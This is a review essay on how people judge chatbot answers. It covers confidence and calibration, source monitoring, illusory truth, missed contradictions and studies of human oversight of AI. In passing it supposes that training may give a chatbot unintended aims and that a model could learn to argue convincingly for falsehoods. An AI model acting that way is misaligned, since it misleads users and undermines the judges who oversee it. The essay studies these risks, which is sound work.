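Suppose a bad product would leave the buyer 6 units worse off and earn the seller a commission of $c$. In a simplified version of the model, the seller recommends it whenever $(1-\lambda)c$ exceeds $6\lambda$. A seller who gives both sides equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$) recommends it for any commission above 6, while a close friend with $\lambda = 0.8$ would need more than 24. If the seller would recommend good and bad products alike, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the buyer should ignore it.

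People discount deliberate advice, though sometimes only slightly. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which players had two seconds to estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles. They then either received a number as advice from another player or secretly observed another player's answer. On average, they moved their estimates 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards an observed answer.

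To apply this reasoning to a chatbot, the user needs values for $\lambda$ and $R_S$, and both are hard to determine. The developer wants customers to return, which favours accurate answers when customers can recognise them and pleasing ones when they cannot. Training may also have given the system aims that the developer did not want. Nobody can give the user the plain description that the children in Mascaro and Sperber's studies received. The chatbot's friendliness cannot replace that description, because a developer can train a chatbot to be polite to everyone regardless of the quality of its answers.

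### Confidence and what it costs to be wrong

Listeners who know nothing else about a speaker often go by confidence. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) had pairs of people confer to identify a target when only one of them had strong information about it. In a task with faces, people who knew the answer were more confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners. But the partners had nothing to gain from bluffing because their interests were aligned. Among advisers more generally, confidence is at best weakly linked to accuracy, according to *Trust is a two way street*, and it persuades even when advisers inflate it strategically.

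Listeners tend to stop favouring a confident speaker once they catch a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave people written testimony from witnesses who were either certain or unsure. Jarrett (2007) describes the experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read about a theft on a campus. They found the certain witness more credible unless the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong, in which case they found the unsure witness more credible. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They preferred the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then preferred the less confident one.

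The witnesses in the second experiment had made the same mistake, so accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn something about a speaker's calibration, meaning how well the speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants but five- and six-year-olds did not. Using calibration takes mental effort, and adults got worse at it when they had to do a second task at the same time. Somebody rating many AI answers in a hurry may have the same difficulty.

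Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain why listeners have some reason to believe confident speakers. A speaker who sounds sure accepts a greater loss of reputation if the message proves wrong. In their experiments, people received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender and tended to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more. A sender also lost more trust when people had followed her for her confidence than when they had followed her for her competence, which fits the idea that confidence works as a commitment.

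The penalty for overconfidence depends on how the speaker shows confidence. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had people evaluate possible collaborators or advisers before and after seeing how well these candidates had performed. Candidates who had said they were sure and then did badly were rated worse than cautious ones. Those who had shown confidence only by their manner, such as their posture or tone of voice, were still rated better than cautious ones. They could plausibly deny having claimed anything. When the experimenters tied the confident manner to a specific claim that could prove false, the advantage disappeared and overconfidence counted against the candidates.

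A chatbot has no such reputation to lose. Its developer does, and can lose customers if that reputation suffers, but it depends on a general impression formed over a huge number of answers. One confident error will hardly affect it, particularly if the user never finds out. The developer's reputation is therefore some reason to believe that the product is good overall, but little reason to trust its confident answers more than its hesitant ones.

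A chatbot's assured tone, with no stated probability, is probably closest to the confident manner in the experiments by Tenney, Meikle and colleagues. Asking the system for numbers removes the deniability that a confident tone allows. If it states 90% confidence in each of a thousand answers, testers can count how many were right and publish the result. The developer can also penalise confident mistakes during training, which may make them rarer even with no reputation at stake. Both remedies work only on questions whose answers somebody can find out.

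### Choosing between a person and a machine

Young children sometimes judge machines more strictly than they judge people. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about four on average, to learn words from a voice assistant, a robot or a human that had been accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but tended to trust the humans even when the humans had been wrong.

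Young children's leniency towards inaccurate people seems to fade with age. Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes a study by Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin of children aged three to five. The younger children were more likely to accept information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted both. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) likewise found in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* that three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with whichever was accurate.

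Some studies find that children prefer to trust people, but in one by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, covered in PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children trusted a robot over a human. They watched videos online, and the robot's novelty may have helped it. How adults describe a machine also affects children's trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, children thought robots with any kind of mind were better informants than a robot without one. A developer could therefore make children trust a chatbot more by describing it differently, without making it more accurate.

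In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle- and high-school students built their own chatbots and rated how much they trusted them. Researchers scored the quality of the designs. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the scores warranted, while high-school students' trust matched the scores better. The two groups had different settings and lessons, so age may not explain the difference. Some students seemed to care more about whether a chatbot served its purpose than whether its answers were correct.

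Among adults, distrust of other people may push some towards AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call this "deferred trust" in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The choices were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They chose AI more often than people for factual questions, and people more often for social and moral ones. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often.

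The study is small, and its format could have produced part of this result. Students had to pick one of five advisers, so anyone who ruled out the three humans had only machines left, even if they trusted machines no more than other students did. If deferred trust is real, it is a poor form of source monitoring, because good reasons to doubt a priest or a parent are not evidence that a chatbot is right.

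In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* reports an experiment in which adults estimated quantities and gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than their own first guess. Seeing or requesting an explanation made them rely on the advice more, but they relied on it less when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor.

Telling people how reliable a chatbot is may do little to change how much they trust it. Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 adults a video of a first responder using a chatbot in an emergency. Some learned beforehand that it was about 75% correct, and some of these also saw colours marking the more and less certain parts of its answers. Neither this information nor humanlike language significantly changed their trust. But people who had heard nothing about the chatbot's reliability put it at about 69% on average, so 75% was close to what people already assumed.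 Many of those who received the information did not remember receiving it. A more surprising figure, such as 30%, would have been a better test.

### Forgetting who said it

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account of source memory in *Source Monitoring* (1993). On their account, people usually have to infer a memory's origin from its qualities, such as how much sound, place and feeling it contains, or whether it includes the effort of working something out. For example, a vivid memory of a voice in a kitchen probably came from a conversation. People make mistakes when memories from different sources have similar qualities.

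Conversations with a chatbot seem likely to cause such mistakes because they mostly take place on the same screen, with no voice or change of scene, and the user's ideas alternate with the chatbot's. This may partly explain why people misattributed the chatbot's ideas in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues.

Losing track of the source can also make a discredited message more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible, attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first the trustworthy sources changed more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trustworthy sources had fallen and agreement with the untrustworthy ones had risen. The students could still name the sources when asked,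 so they had stopped connecting the sources with the claims more than they had forgotten them.

Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín reviewed later experiments in 2004 and found that the effect was stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message. If it works the same way with AI, a warning at the end of a chatbot's answer will lose its influence sooner than the answer does, and a warning at the start should do better. Someone who rates an answer immediately has little need to remember its source. The danger is greater for a researcher who builds on an AI system's answers for months and then learns that the system was unreliable. Saved conversations will show what the system wrote, but not which of the researcher's current beliefs came from it.

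## How readers check claims against their knowledge and for contradictions

People can compare a claim with what they already know and look for contradictions in it without knowing the speaker's track record or guessing at their motives. Both checks should therefore work on a chatbot's answer much as they do on a neighbour's. Psychologists disagree about how readily people do either check.

### Does understanding begin as belief?

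In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had people learn supposed words of Hopi, a Native American language. As Sperber and colleagues describe it, participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded during the signal, and participants had to press a key. In a later test, this distraction made them more likely to remember false sentences as true, but not true sentences as false.

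Gilbert explained this with Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort and that a distraction can prevent. If people understood a statement first and judged it afterwards, as Descartes thought, the distraction should also have made them mistake true statements for false ones. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tried a task with more at stake in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some statements as false. Those who had to do a second task while reading recommended prison terms that shifted in the direction the false statements suggested. Essays such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* brought the idea to readers outside psychology. If the idea is right, somebody who rates AI answers in a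 hurry will end up believing many of the false ones.

Sperber and colleagues object that nobody has a reason to care whether a Monishna is a star, or can infer anything from learning that it isn't. In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov repeated the experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father". This time, people did not automatically accept the false statements.

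Gilbert's participants also had no knowledge to check what they read against. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) included statements that participants could check. Thirty-six students learned whether statements were true or false, with or without a distracting tone, and later verified them under time pressure. The students had firm beliefs about some statements ("Soft soap is edible") and weak ones or none about others ("Toothpaste contains sulfur"). Distraction lowered accuracy on unfamiliar falsehoods from 55% to 45%, as Gilbert would expect. (Late answers counted as wrong, so guessing would not score 50%.) On falsehoods that clashed with firm beliefs, accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%. That drop could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect.

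In two further experiments, participants only had to say whether a word was spelled correctly. They still found it harder to answer "yes" when the word completed a false sentence, and harder to answer "no" when it completed a true one. They were evidently checking the sentences without being told to, which is hard to reconcile with the view that checking is an optional second step.

Readers therefore seem to check plausibility quickly and routinely, but only when they have relevant knowledge. A judge who knows much less about the subject than the AI system will often, like Gilbert's participants, have no knowledge to check a claim against. Such a judge should at least avoid rating answers while doing something else.

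### Do people believe too much or too little?

Hugo Mercier, who helped develop the account of epistemic vigilance, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. He reviews propaganda, advertising and political campaigns and finds that they change few minds and succeed mostly when their message matches what people already think. He also suspects that people hold many popular falsehoods differently from ordinary beliefs. In 2016, many Americans accepted a rumour that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child-abuse ring, but hardly any acted as though children were in danger there. On Mercier's account, a listener who cannot check a claim properly falls back on prior beliefs and rejects more claims, whereas Gilbert predicts that such a listener will accept more.

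Experiments on advice support Mercier. In Watson and Morgan's task with coloured circles, players moved only about a third of the way towards another player's estimate, whether they received it as advice or observed it in secret. If two players are equally accurate and make independent errors, moving halfway is best on average. Fear of deception explains little of the shortfall, since a player who doesn't know they are being observed can't be trying to deceive the observer.

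Repetition is harder for Mercier to explain. People are more likely to call a statement true if they have seen it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in falsehoods that contradicted what participants knew, like "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that the effect disappears when people know the answer.

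In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer dispute how much the result shows about knowledge, because a falsehood counted as "known" in Fazio's materials if as few as 60% of a test group had answered it correctly. They had 198 people rate how interesting 60 statements were, then judge those 60 and 60 new ones as true or false. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for wildly implausible ones. A model in which people consult their knowledge first, and use familiarity only when that fails, fitted these answers much better than a model with the reverse order. In a second experiment, a helpful hint before each statement made people far better at telling true from false but did not shrink the effect of repetition.

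Knowledge weakens the effect of repetition but doesn't eliminate it. The effect is small, and one repetition will not persuade many people that soap is food. But a chatbot may repeat a misconception from its training in hundreds of answers, and someone who rates those answers all day will find the misconception more familiar by the evening. *The illusory certainty* reports that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgments, whether or not the statement is true, so these raters may not notice that they have become less reliable.

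### Contradictions that readers miss

If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but readers often overlook contradictions. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people short paragraphs with contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradictions. When these readers later recalled the text, they often left out one or both of the statements or explained the contradiction away. Otero and Kintsch think such readers give too much weight to their first interpretation of the whole text or to their prior beliefs.

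Warning readers does not solve the problem. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 students that some texts contained contradictions and asked the students to find them. The students could reread as much as they liked. The contradictory sentences were next to each other at the end of the text. In one text, a sentence about "erratic changes" in voters' opinions came just before a sentence that explained "this stability".

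Only 5 of 47 readers missed the contradiction when the text was a single paragraph and the last sentence referred back to the earlier claim with a phrase like "this stability". When the text had three paragraphs and the last sentence presented the contradictory claim as new, 29 of 47 missed it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers match a phrase like "this stability" with what came before, and so notice the conflict, but simply add new information to what they have read.

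Of the 29 who missed it, 24 rated their understanding at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, as did 16 of the 18 who found it. Readers' sense that they understood the text was therefore almost useless for telling whether they had checked it. A rater who reports that an AI's explanation was perfectly clear may also have failed to check it, particularly if the explanation was long.

Readers may register inconsistencies without being aware of them. *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) reports experiments in which people read more slowly when a sentence was inconsistent with the text before it, but overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies when they had to judge whether the sentences were consistent. When the sentences were turned into direct questions, people answered those based on inconsistent sentences about as accurately as those based on consistent ones. Someone checking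 a long AI answer might therefore do better with specific questions ("Did opinions become more stable?") than with a general instruction to look for mistakes.

### When agreement is evidence

A judge learns more from finding a contradiction than from checking carefully and finding none, because a false story can be consistent. Several accounts that agree seem more convincing than a single consistent one. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently.

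Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), worked out what this argument requires. Agreement makes a story more probable only if each witness is at least slightly more likely to tell it when it is true than when it is false. The witnesses must also be independent, which means that once we know whether the story is true, learning what one said tells us nothing more about what the other will say. Both books prove that, even then, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

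Take a claim that has a 50% chance of being true, and witnesses who each judge such claims correctly 70% of the time. One witness who confirms the claim raises its probability to 70%. If a second, independent witness confirms it too, the odds become

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 5.4$$

which is a probability of about 84%. Two witnesses who toss coins leave it at 50%, however well they agree.

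Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose two witnesses independently choose from ten equally likely suspects. Each names the guilty one 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. A suspect named by one witness has a 30% chance of being guilty, but a suspect named by both has a 62% chance, because two random errors seldom coincide. Errors coincide much more often when they have a common cause, such as a misleading newspaper photograph that both witnesses saw.

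Now replace the two witnesses in the 70% example with two answers from one AI model. To invent some figures, say that on nine questions in ten the model gives the same verdict however often somebody asks. On the remaining questions, each answer is a fresh attempt. The model is right 70% of the time in either case. The odds that a claim is true after two confirmations are then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.7^2}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.3^2}=\frac{0.679}{0.279}\approx 2.4$$

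or a probability of 71%, so the second answer has added about one percentage point. Ten matching answers would leave the probability at about 70%, while ten independent witnesses would raise it above 99.9%. Asking again is still useful when the answers differ, since the judge then knows that one of them is wrong.

Consulting another developer's model should help more, but perhaps not as much as consulting a second person, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Sperber and colleagues note that beliefs widely shared among people also often spread from a single source, and that those who pass them on seldom have independent reasons for trusting that source. They suspect that people notice this dependence in conversation, where it is obvious, but overlook it when a belief has spread through a whole population. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same answer could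 create such a consensus, and people who then checked the answer with one another would seem to find confirmation.

### Surprising truths from a better-informed speaker

The more an AI system knows that its judge does not, the more often its true answers will conflict with the judge's beliefs. People who see the sun cross the sky and feel no motion underfoot have good reason to doubt that the earth moves. A judge who rejects everything that seems implausible will miss such truths, but still needs plausibility as a test to catch falsehoods.

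How costly each mistake is depends on who is better informed. Take again the judge who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI that is right on 90%, with independent errors. In 100 answers, the AI will contradict the judge 34 times and be right in 27 of those cases. A judge who rejects every conflicting answer loses 27 truths to avoid 7 falsehoods, and ends up right 70% of the time, as if there were no AI. A judge who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time but will believe 10 falsehoods. In general, if the AI's accuracy is $a$ and the judge's is $j$, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

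$$\frac{a(1-j)}{a(1-j)+j(1-a)}$$

which exceeds one half only when $a$ is greater than $j$. If the AI is right just 50% of the time, it will be wrong in 35 of the 50 cases where it contradicts the judge, and stubbornness becomes the better policy.

The judge needs to know how accurate the AI is on the questions in dispute, and its overall accuracy may be misleading. An AI could be right on 90% of all questions but wrong on most of those where its answer seems absurd to people.

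The judge can at least vary the policy with the strength of the belief. Someone who is right 99% of the time about a certain kind of question should still mostly reject contrary answers from the AI that is right 90% of the time, because the AI will be right in only about 8% of such disagreements. But this works only if people's certainty matches their accuracy, and on some simple questions it doesn't. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Most people answer 10 cents, and in one study by Wim De Neys and colleagues, those who did were on average more than 80% confident.

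Readers seem to rely on the source mainly when they can't judge a claim from their own knowledge. In *When does source information help?* (2020), people were more likely to rate a statement as true when it came from a competent source, but the effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for ones they could recognise as true or false. Relying on their own knowledge is reasonable if it is sound, but if it isn't, a source's expertise will do little to persuade them of a surprising truth, and the speaker will have to give an argument.

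### Arguments that people recognise as right

The bat-and-ball problem is hard to solve but easy to check. A ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 cost $1.10 together and differ by $1. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this problem and two like it to 42 students in Paris. After answering, each student read a short argument for one of the answers. The arguments were lightly edited transcripts of earlier participants justifying their answers aloud, and contained no expressions of confidence. When students who had answered wrongly read a correct argument, they switched to the right answer 45% of the time. No student gave up a right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one, though this rests on a few dozen cases at most.

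When working alone, 10% to 20% of people solve the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins" because one person who has understood the problem can usually convince the rest. Trouche and colleagues found it among adults and ten-year-olds, even when the person with the right answer was not the most confident. Many participants could then solve new problems of the same type, so they had understood the argument and were not just deferring.

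Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether a correct answer could spread through a whole class. They divided 226 students into 12 groups of 11 to 25. In half of the groups, students discussed the problems with their neighbours, and in the other half they could only look at their neighbours' answers. The correct answers spread in the groups that discussed the problems but hardly at all in the others. Further experiments showed that a single written argument was enough and that people could pass it on without loss. The number of people who held the answer made no difference, and their authority made little difference.

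These results support Mercier's view that people are better at evaluating arguments than at producing them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), he and Sperber call people's evaluation of others' reasons "much more objective and demanding". This would help people judge AI, since the AI produces the arguments and the human judge only has to evaluate them.

However, a member with the correct answer persuades the group only on some kinds of problem. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions in 1986. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem within it. The members who are wrong must know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution. Whoever has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Few questions about politics, taste or the future meet the first two conditions.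 A long mathematical proof meets them for specialists, but other people may not know enough mathematics to recognise that it is correct. Claidière and colleagues chose puzzles that any participant could follow, and they note that most surprising scientific theories are not like this. People usually accept such theories because they trust teachers and scientists.

Even on problems that meet the conditions, people can adopt a wrong answer because the person giving it is more confident. In 1997, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident member was wrong. Trouche and colleagues suspect that some people in experiments like this reach the right answer by luck and so have no good argument for it. In their own work,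 they used questions that people seldom get right without understanding them. Someone judging an AI system cannot choose questions in this way, and the system will sometimes be right but explain its answer badly.

An AI system may also argue well for something false. The wrong arguments in the Paris experiment came from people who had made the mistake themselves, so they were weak ("10 cents, since the bat costs $1"). In an earlier study, Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people arguments written by experts for both the right and the wrong answers to a series of reasoning problems. On most problems, more people moved to the right answer than away from it. But Trouche and colleagues point out that the experts may have found it hard to argue equally well for an answer they knew to be wrong. A model trained on which arguments people accept might be better at this.

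## People judging answers from a chatbot that is usually right

When a chatbot is usually right, its users have to spot the few answers that are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this from the chatbot's explanations, and compared them with the model itself. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so the researchers used the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question as its confidence in that option. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

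Researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well the users' confidence does. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error:

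$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m\rvert$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence in that bin, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of correct answers. The users' error was about 0.29 for GPT-3.5, much larger than the models' error. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the answers' accuracy.

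The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and users tell right answers from wrong ones. Models assigned higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, while users did so only 59% to 60% of the time. Users were about as good at this as people are at picking the liar out of a pair of strangers.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could tell them apart at least as well when the chatbot gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

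People did respond sensibly to such phrases. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. But people's own answers became no more accurate, because they had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they didn't, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Better wording would be more useful to a rater, who can pass a doubtful answer to an expert.

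This remedy requires the model's confidence to be reasonably accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were better calibrated about answers supplied by a user than about their own. A developer might therefore get a more accurate confidence rating by asking a model to rate its answer as though somebody else had written it.

### Questioning the chatbot

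Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people would do better if they could question the chatbot. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language few people speak. They first gave a probability for each answer on their own, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave a new probability. The researchers told them the chatbot was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. They also taught participants ways to catch mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and asking again, or asking about specific facts first.

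People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the conversation. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the chatbot's direct answer.

Each person faced one question on which that direct answer was wrong. On that question, 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right answer, fewer than the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin, and the other 120 agreed with the wrong one. In the other 576 cases, the direct answer was right, but people rejected it roughly 100 times. Telling these people to trust the chatbot less would have reduced the first kind of error but increased the second.

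The conversations helped people a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. They typically multiplied the odds people gave to the chatbot's direct answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, whereas a good check would have lowered the odds when the answer was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended well. In 40 of them, the person had caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot had supported the right answer this time. Coherence checking therefore succeeded in at most a fifth of the cases that needed it, and it depended on GPT-3.5 being inconsistent.

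Half of the participants had first read arguments by the chatbot for both answers. They moved less towards its direct answer and were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. In an unplanned analysis, they did better on the questions where the chatbot was wrong, which is mildly encouraging for debate. However, their final probabilities were less accurate by a standard score than the other group's. The other group had mostly deferred with confidence to a chatbot that was right three times in four, which improved their scores.

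### Checking its answers online

Participants in the first study could not look anything up, and many may have hurried. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave one probability before reading GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of the word "klaku" for a Lojban translation.

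The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and the rest were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. This remained true in a second wave, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. The way people check long answers may also contribute. If a wrong answer contains nine true statements and one false one, someone who confirms five of the true ones will feel reassured without having checked the false one.

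Ten other people researched the questions without AI. They were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the freelancers who had read GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people is weak evidence, but reading the AI's answer seems to have brought both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's accuracy.

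These versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023. Newer models are right more often, so people have fewer errors to find but more reason to expect none. These models still make serious mistakes. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites an audit in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to test whether people learn to distrust a bad chatbot. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half of the time or never, depending on the group. Students who tried the questions alone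 got 47% right.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had been consistently right and 21% of the time if it had been consistently wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of wrong answers did not make participants less likely to follow the chatbot. Trust mostly started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. These experiments differ in design from those of Recchia and colleagues, but both suggest that people who don't know a subject learn little about a chatbot's accuracy by talking to it.

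### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. In their experiment, people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who answered wrongly had longer conversations, sending 5.6 messages on average compared with 4.5 for people who answered correctly. In a replication, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

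A person who answers the questions they know and accepts a model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone catching an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and knows which ones these are. Alone, guessing the rest, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5%. If the model is right on 70% of every kind of question, the two together score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, nine points more than the model alone. If the model is right on 95%, they score 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone. Oversight that works this way will stop being useful as models improve.

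The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. It also does not cover the other half of the 2022 experiment, in which people answered questions about a text. People with the model again beat the model alone, but conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Still, the explanation fits the failure in Recchia's first study, where the topics were so obscure that participants could contribute few answers of their own.

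### Do chatbots get past vigilance?

Psychologists who study pilots and doctors have long described automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that the bias gets worse when people have a lot to think about. They also describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the AI was better, adding a person typically lowered its accuracy.

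Maynard distinguishes trust in chatbots from automation bias, which he describes as a failure to check a machine that people know to be a machine. He thinks a chatbot also triggers the habits by which people come to trust each other. He calls its fluency, helpfulness and apparent disinterest "honest non-signals", because the chatbot really has these features but they carry less information than they would in a person.

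Maynard argues that advertising is easier to discount than a chatbot's answer because advertising claims obviously take little effort to make and the advertiser obviously wants the customer's money. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took work and addresses the user's own question, and the chatbot appears to have nothing to gain.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. Jones and colleagues found that people followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the human advisers were other participants and may simply have argued less well.

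Other evidence limits the hypothesis. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4 in the same polished style. The accurate dialogue received an average credibility rating of 5.3 out of 7. A dialogue with claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain" received 3.7, and one in which muscles produced electromagnetic fields that realigned the nerves received 3.4. The students still checked plausibility when the writing was fluent, at least on a subject they knew something about. But they rated the odd claims only slightly higher than the absurd ones, so they might have believed a subtler falsehood.

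Maynard expects people to be better protected when they have been warned, the stakes are high, they know the subject and they get clear feedback on errors. Recchia's freelancers had a warning and, in the second wave, a bonus for being right, yet they still grew more confident in wrong answers. Either these protections are weaker than Maynard expects or fluency was not the cause. The freelancers had also heard that GPT-4 was usually right, which is a good reason to trust it however it writes. An experiment that gave people the same answers in polished and clumsy prose would better test whether fluency was the cause.

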